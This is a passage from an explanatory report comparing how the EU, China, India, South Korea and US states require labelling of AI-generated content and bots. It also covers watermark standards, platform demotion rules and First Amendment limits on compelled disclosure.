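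On paper, the fake retired teacher breaks this rule every time he replies to a parent. But the duty falls on the provider, so it works best against companies that sell ready-made agents. An operator who connects a language model to an account himself may count as a provider, but the Act defines providers as people who put a system into service under their own name or trademark, which fits badly with someone who is hiding. The fake teacher's posts on school policy are also text of public interest, but an operator who runs the account privately out of a grudge has no duty to label them.

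The duty has two further gaps. It does not apply to replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation, although the Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. The researchers on r/ChangeMyView checked every comment before posting it. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission says that researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation need not disclose the AI. A repeat of the Reddit experiment might therefore comply with Article 50, though research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

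### Marks that software can read

The duty to mark AI output began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for systems already on the market. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave existing systems the extra four months. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Nobody has to mark or label images and videos generated before August.

The EU's AI Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a company can meet that standard. It generally calls for both a signed record and an invisible watermark on images, video and audio. Pasted text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

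Companies that sign the Code must also offer a free detector, but they may limit access to the plain-text detector to verified experts because its results can mislead. The Code names regulators, fact-checkers and researchers among these experts, but not social media platforms. It only encourages AI companies to build detectors into platforms, although platforms could use the marks more than anyone else.

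The Code describes detection that works without marks as not yet "mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements, and makes it optional. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, and it explains why the EU put the burden on AI companies. But a mark is useful on a social feed only if it survives the upload, and the Code merely encourages platforms to preserve it.

Interoperability is the hardest of the four requirements. A platform that receives an unknown picture may have to try one company's detector after another. The Code suggests a "signpost", an openly readable mark showing which detector to use. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported that common technical standards were still unfinished at the December deadline (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

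By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not X or TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta announced its decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), describing it as part of labelling work that it began in February 2024. It signed only the half of the code for AI companies, and neither half obliges a platform to label what its users post.

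### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so an influencer agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other cases, and anyone can complain to them. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October, and 凤凰网科技 describes it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. If so, no national body was fully set up when the duties began in August.

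### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's rules for platforms are in a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, for example to elections and public debate. One way to do so, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make sure that generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic are "distinguishable through prominent markings".

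The European Commission points out that, unlike Article 50, this provision applies to the platform that spreads the material and covers any method of fakery. It would therefore apply to the looped video of Joe Biden. The market video also falls within its wording, but a platform could reasonably decide that the video poses no risk worth acting on. The provision does not cover text, so it does not apply to the fake teacher.

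Platforms' general duty under the DSA is to take reasonable and proportionate measures, and prominent marking is one of the options it lists. This flexibility is necessary because platforms still miss many deepfakes, but it makes it hard to say when a platform has done too little. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

The DSA is also the only one of these laws that deals directly with reduced reach. It neither requires platforms to demote machine-generated posts nor forbids them to. It gives users rights when a platform demotes a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms:

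1. The platform must tell the author what it did, which rule it applied and on what facts, and whether it used automated tools.
2. The author can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software alone cannot decide it.
3. The author can take the dispute to an independent body approved by a national regulator. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but the author can still go to court.

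In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by making the account of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, harder to find without properly explaining why.

Meta's penalty for unlabelled AI posts clearly triggers these rights, because the author has broken a published rule. It is less clear whether LinkedIn's treatment of "AI slop" does, because a platform could argue that it ranked a dull post low, as it does with millions of others, and did not punish anyone. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings but not to justify each result, which gives them a reason to describe a demotion as ordinary ranking. The duty to give reasons does not cover deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, so spam farms cannot use it to learn how a platform caught them.

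### China makes everyone responsible

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI companies, platforms, app stores and the people who post. *The Label Mandate*, a newsletter article by jeffxiong, describes two kinds of label. Visible labels tell the audience that AI made the content. On video, they must appear at the start and take up at least 5% of the picture's height. Embedded labels, stored in the file's metadata, record the AI company, a content number and the time.

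Chinese platforms must check what people upload, and the measures set different wording for different levels of certainty:

1. If the file's metadata shows that AI made it, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it can tell viewers that it suspects AI.

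This scale is better designed than a single "AI-generated" tag because its wording allows for doubt. But the third step relies on detection that the EU's Code describes as immature. According to jeffxiong, Chinese systems sometimes flag human work, which frustrates digital artists who use sophisticated editing tools.

China's measures do not exempt private people or harmless posts. A hobbyist who posts a machine-generated video must declare it, and the platform must label it. Fines can reach 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and serious cases can lead to criminal charges. The measures do not require platforms to reduce the reach of labelled posts.

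In May 2026 China's internet regulator required platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing a short video, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The labels cover fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content and personal opinions. People who filmed real events can choose "no label required", which viewers do not see.

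This order combines a process label with something closer to a harm label, because it also covers staged videos made with an ordinary camera. But uploaders can choose only one label, so the maker of an AI-generated drama has to decide whether to tell viewers that it is fictional or that it is AI-made. Viewers also can't see when an uploader has selected "no label required", so a liar who selects it can post an unmarked video on a platform where viewers have learned to expect labels. The implied authenticity effect could therefore be stronger there than where labels are voluntary.

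China has published large enforcement figures, but they reveal little about the labelling rules:

| Campaign | Reported result | What it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | More than 960,000 items removed, about 3,700 accounts penalised | Misuse of AI, before the labelling measures took effect |
| One week in January 2026 | About 4,871 videos removed by seven platforms | AI-altered versions of classic dramas and historical figures |
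| January to May 2026 | More than 520,000 short videos removed, over 68,000 accounts penalised | Illegal short videos, including staged ones |

jeffxiong reports the first two campaigns and Xinhua the third. None of the figures counts posts that broke the law only by lacking a label. They show that Chinese platforms remove material quickly when the government tells them to. They do not show what share of AI posts carry a label, which would take an independent audit like those of Western platforms.

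### India makes platforms check what users declare

In February 2026, India changed its Information Technology Rules, which set the conditions platforms must meet to keep "safe harbour", their legal protection from liability for what users post. The changes cover "synthetically generated information", meaning artificially made or altered audio and visual material that seems real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. The definition excludes text on its own, routine edits, and good-faith improvements to quality or accessibility.

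In India, services that offer tools for making synthetic material must label it prominently and embed a permanent identifier in it where this is technically feasible. Social media companies with at least five million registered users in the country must also ask users before publication whether a post is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to verify the answer, and label the post if it is.

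The evidence indicates that platforms cannot fully meet the second of these duties, because they have only a classifier's guess once an uploader has removed the signals from a file. The word "reasonable" gives platforms some leeway, but a platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic material can lose its safe harbour for it. A cautious company might therefore label real footage as synthetic whenever its software is unsure.

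India softened its labeling proposal before adopting it. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of an audio clip, but the final version requires only that the label be prominent. The government also cut the time platforms have to obey an official removal order from 36 hours to three for all unlawful posts.

The Indian rules probably cover the hobbyist's market video, because viewers would take its shoppers for real people. If so, he must declare it and the platform must label it. The rules do not cover the nurse's written translations or the fake teacher's comments. They do not require platforms to demote a properly labelled post.

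### South Korea starts with AI companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like Article 50, it places the disclosure duty on businesses. A company that offers a generative AI service must tell users in advance that the service uses AI and label the service's output. For ordinary output, the label can be machine-readable if the company also tells the user at least once that AI made it. Realistic synthetic images, video and audio need a notice that people can clearly recognise, though the duty is lighter for artistic works.

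People who only use such a service to make something have no duty, so the hobbyist can post the market video as he likes. A platform that only hosts the video has no duty either. South Korea exempts more people than the EU does, because a professional video maker who uses someone else's AI tool generally counts as a user too, but would be a deployer in the EU.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act has no rule on reach. Platforms can meet its requirements, but the AI company's notice may not reach the audience. If a user crops out the notice before posting, the Act does not require anyone to restore it.

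### The laws compared

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | EU: Digital Services Act | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | AI companies and professional users | Platforms; the marking provision applies only to very large ones | AI companies, platforms, app stores and everyone who posts | Providers of AI tools, platforms and people who post on large platforms | AI businesses |
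| **What triggers the duty** | Any AI output for machine-readable marks; deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text for visible labels; conversation with an AI | Risk from media that falsely appear authentic, however made; demotion under the platform's rules | Any AI-generated content; every short video, including those made without AI | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Output of generative AI, with stricter rules for realistic media |
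| **Form of the mark** | Both | Visible | Both | Both | Either for ordinary output; a recognisable notice for realistic media |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 6% of turnover | 100,000 yuan, or criminal charges in serious cases | Loss of safe harbour | 30 million won |
| **Reach** | No rule | Reasons and appeal after a demotion under the platform's rules | No duty to demote labelled posts | No duty to demote labelled posts | No rule |
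| **Hobbyist's market video** | The AI company marks the file; the hobbyist does nothing | The platform may label it | The hobbyist declares it and the platform labels it | Probably the same as in China | The AI company labels it; the hobbyist does nothing |
| **Hardest thing to deliver** | Marks that work across companies and survive an upload; reliable marks on text | Finding fakes that carry no signal | Spotting undeclared AI content | Verifying what users declare | Keeping the notice attached after the user exports the file |

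## Disclosure laws in the United States and the free speech limits on them

Unlike the EU and China, the United States has no national rule on labelling machine-generated posts. A few states have written their own, but the First Amendment limits how far they can go because it restricts laws that require speech as well as laws that suppress it.

### California's bot law

S.B. 1001, whose early version the EFF opposed, took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person who uses a bot to communicate with somebody in California breaks the law only if three things are true:

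1. The person intends to mislead the other about the bot's artificial identity.
2. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the other person about the content of the communication.
3. The aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election.

The law does not hold people liable if they clearly disclose that the account is a bot. It defines a bot as an account on which people are responsible for almost none of the activity, and it puts no duty on platforms.

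These conditions exclude most of the accounts that worry people. The researchers on r/ChangeMyView were not selling anything or seeking votes, and a person approved each comment. The men who promoted the dating app Goose meet the commercial condition, but the law covers them only if software ran their accounts. It covers the fake retired teacher if he tries to sway a school board election, but not if he only argues about reading programmes. Even in the election case, a prosecutor would have to find his operator and prove the operator's intent.

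The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) noted that S.B. 1001 sets no penalty and does not let private individuals sue. The firm expected California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. There seems to be no well-known case of such enforcement. Legislators have not updated the law. A bill to amend it passed the State Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

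### Provenance data and synthetic performers

California's AI Transparency Act applies first to AI companies. The legislature delayed its start until 2 August 2026, the day the EU's Article 50 began to apply. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must offer a free tool that detects images, video and audio made by those generators. They must also embed a hidden mark in that output and let users add a visible one.

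AB 853, a 2025 amendment, extends the Act to platforms with more than two million users, starting 1 January 2027. According to LexBlog, these platforms must detect provenance data that meets certain standards, show users that it exists, and let them inspect it easily. They also must not knowingly remove it. Penalties are $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853* (2025).

California's rule goes further than the EU, where the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their upload test that platforms often ignored or lost the signals in a file, and the rule addresses this weakness too. But it covers only data still in the file, so a platform need not run a classifier or label a video whose signals somebody removed before uploading it. The Act also doesn't cover text.

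From January, AB 853 also bars sites that let people download AI models from knowingly offering one that fails to add the required marks, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Makers of cameras and phones will have similar duties for devices they first produce from 2028, which should give more genuine photographs a provenance record.

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who creates a commercial advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer", meaning a digitally created human, that they know it contains. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the duty applies even if the advertisement misleads no one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. The agency behind the AI influencer would therefore need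 a disclosure when she advertises a handbag, but not when she posts about her fictional weekend.

### No federal rule yet

Congress has considered labelling bills since 2023. The AI Labeling Act of 2023 would have made AI companies put a clear notice on their output, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024 would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made substantially with AI. Neither became law. The Federal Communications Commission also made a proposal for political advertisements in 2024, but it concerned broadcasters rather than social media and has not produced a binding rule.

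The federal government might also override state laws. In January, Hilfer (2026) warned in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* that an executive order by President Trump had left the future of state AI laws unclear. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress could override it, as could a federal agency acting within powers that Congress gave it. Congress has not passed a general law of that kind, so the state rules stand unless a court blocks them.

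### When government can compel a disclosure

A court usually first asks what kind of speech the law affects. If the speech is neither advertising nor a campaign's paid message, a law that dictates part of its content normally faces "strict scrutiny". Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would work.

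A disclosure law can violate the First Amendment even when the words it requires are true. North Carolina once made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1988, in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, although the information was factual and donors might have wanted it. A law requiring an "AI-generated" label on every machine-made poem or political cartoon would have the same problem.

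Advertising gets weaker protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. Under *Zauderer*, government can generally compel sellers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

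The usual justification for disclosure rules in advertising is that sellers know their own products and customers rely on what sellers tell them. Sellers also have a financial reason to keep advertising, so a disclosure rule is unlikely to silence them. A political speaker may have no financial reason to keep speaking, and government has an interest in burdening its critics.

New York's rule on synthetic performers fits *Zauderer* fairly well because a disclosure such as "This model is AI-generated" is short and factual. An advertiser could object that the rule applies even when nobody is misled, or that a generated model's face has no bearing on the product. Some courts have accepted reasons other than preventing deception, such as telling shoppers where their meat comes from, but the Supreme Court has not settled how far such reasons can justify disclosure rules.

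Current cases on company disclosures show the same uncertainty. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Elon Musk's company xAI has also appealed to the Ninth Circuit after a lower court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

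In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsor, reasoning that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it ruled for a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The two cases suggest that a state has more room to require a notice on a campaign's paid advertisement than on an ordinary person's post about the same election.

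### The California rulings

California tested that difference in September 2024 with two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label.

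Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", sued at once. He had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire", and had marked the video as parody. His lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that the label California required was too large to fit on his videos.

Judge John Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 because the state had not chosen the least restrictive means, as his order for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) explains. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws for good. For AB 2839 he gave several reasons:

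- The law discriminated by viewpoint, and California had gone straight to censorship when fact-checking and replies from other speakers might have worked.
- It let people sue who had suffered no harm themselves.
- Its terms were too vague, since California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke the law.
- The compulsory label would "kill the joke", and this burden was enough to make the labelling requirement fail.

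The last reason matters most for disclosure rules. California had argued that AB 2839 only required satirists to add a disclaimer, but the judge held that the requirement itself was unconstitutional. A smaller label might have fared better, but that is uncertain because any warning that a joke is fake can weaken it.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that a judge struck down AB 2655. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the ruling was based on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. A court can therefore strike down a state law that orders platforms to police users' posts without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment.

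California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. The order against AB 2839 protects only the people and companies that sued, but anyone else facing a claim under the law could rely on the same reasoning.

Two more judges have since ruled similarly. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive media" that could harm a candidate or change how people vote, finding that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In September Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law on AI deepfakes in elections (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The dispute concerned campaign material that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons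 (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026).

All of these laws restricted content because it was deceptive, so officials or juries had to decide which political messages misled people. A separate California law that only requires candidates and committees to disclose AI in their advertisements stayed in force after the first Kohls ruling (Los Angeles Times, 2024). To apply that law, officials must determine how an advertisement was made and who paid for it, which is easier to do neutrally than judging whether it misleads people. Harm labels, which the Oversight Board prefers, are therefore much harder for an American government to require than process labels.

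### Whether a machine's words are protected

The First Amendment protects speech made with tools, so a person who chooses a generated picture and posts it is speaking, much as a collage artist is. The nurse's translated posts are plainly her speech. A court would probably treat the weather bot's alerts as its owner's speech too.

The free speech question is harder when nobody has chosen or read the words. One argument for protection is that readers have a right to receive information, whatever its source. The argument against it is that a language model has no opinion to express, and its operator may not know what it wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage of the case to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the issue.

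For most social media rules, this uncertainty may matter less than it seems. The operator of the fake retired teacher account picked the subject, the side and the false biography, so a court could find a human message in the comments even if he never read them. The false biography doesn't automatically remove First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and in the lead opinion, falsehood alone was not enough reason to punish speech. The government has a much stronger case when the lie is part of a fraud.

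### Why platforms may label and demote

Private platforms don't have to pass any of these tests, and the Supreme Court has said that their choices about their feeds are a form of expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform acts much like a newspaper editor when it decides which posts to include and how to order and label them. A state can't interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers.

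Snapchat's exclusion of wholly AI-generated videos and Meta's penalty for unlabelled ones look like choices of this kind. A state would probably lose in court if it banned these policies to protect AI creators. It would probably also lose if it ordered platforms to demote AI posts, because the order would control how platforms arrange their feeds and burden the people whose posts were demoted. Officials can't use threats to get the same result, since the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that government may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on its behalf.

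The majority in *Moody* did not consider feeds whose software responds only to users' behaviour, without applying any standards of the platform's own. A platform that ignores how posts are made and ranks them purely by predicted clicks might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that deliberately demotes AI content.

Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, reports that in June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle declined to decide the Florida case without a trial, although he again treated content moderation as protected.

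It is also unclear whether a state could make platforms explain their demotions, as the EU does. The Florida and Texas laws both required platforms to give users reasons. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether such requirements burden the platforms' expression too heavily, and the answer may depend on how many explanations a platform must write. Without such a law, a creator whose real photograph Meta demotes by mistake has little legal recourse, because Section 230 also protects most decisions to restrict posts.

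### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections showed what this patchwork of laws produces in practice. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted advertisements made at least partly with AI. Its figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and the October count reported by Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*:

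| Published | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | about 52% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October | 220 | more than $137 million | more than 70% |

In the 2024 campaigns the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending. The share without a disclaimer seems to have risen, but part of the rise may be because the researchers looked mainly for deepfakes in May and had added other AI visuals by September. They found some advertisements by searching for disclaimers, so the true share without one is probably higher than the share they found.

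Campaigns also spent more on advertisements without a disclaimer. In September these made up 69% of advertisements but 78% of spending, averaging roughly $550,000 each, compared with about $350,000 for those with a disclaimer.

The 70% figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that AI advertisements ran in Kansas's Senate race and a Missouri House race, and that neither state requires disclosure. Some of the 220 advertisements used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, which a law aimed at deepfakes might not cover. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute much of the missing disclosure to differences between state laws. Calculating a compliance rate would require a separate count of the advertisements that a disclosure law covered.

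New York's law has not guaranteed disclosure either. A video for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani walking through a park and talking about themselves unflatteringly. Small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but the video did not mention AI, as New York law requires in political communications. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, and *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) was still reporting the missing disclosure in late September. A ruling after election day would come too late for voters who had watched the video.

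A disclaimer also does not guarantee that viewers learn about the AI in time. In February, Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, posted a video that showed a rival dancing with a Democrat. Its AI disclaimer appeared only at the end, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Many people on a social feed would have scrolled on before reaching it.

### What governments could require

American governments have the most room to regulate AI companies and advertisers, and much less to regulate ordinary people's posts. The table gives the likely outcome for each policy, though courts have not directly tested most of these policies.

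| Policy | Could a government require it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies mark images, video and audio | Probably | The rule applies to a commercial product and lets users decide whether to add a visible label |
| Platforms preserve and show provenance data | Probably, though platforms may invoke *Moody* or Section 230 | The platform passes on facts already in the file and judges nobody's message |
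| Advertisers disclose synthetic performers | Probably | *Zauderer* allows short, factual notices in advertising |
| Campaigns disclose AI in paid advertisements | Probably, if the notice is short and covers satire sensibly | Courts have upheld notices about who paid, but not yet about how an advertisement was made |
| Bots disclose themselves when selling | Probably | The rule targets commercial deception |
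| Bots disclose themselves when seeking votes | Uncertain | The rule affects political speech and may expose anonymous speakers |
| Everyone labels every machine-generated post | Probably not | The duty would cover art, jokes and private opinions |
| Platforms put harm labels on misleading political posts | Very unlikely | Officials would be deciding which political messages mislead |
| Platforms demote machine-generated posts, or stop demoting them | Very unlikely | *Moody* protects the platform's own choices about its feed |
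| Platforms give reasons when they demote a post | Uncertain | The Supreme Court left the question to lower courts |

Platforms can choose any of these policies. Only a platform could realistically label all machine-made posts or reduce their reach, the two policies that most directly affect harmless posts. The same is true of banning accounts like the fake retired teacher's when he isn't selling anything or trying to influence a vote.
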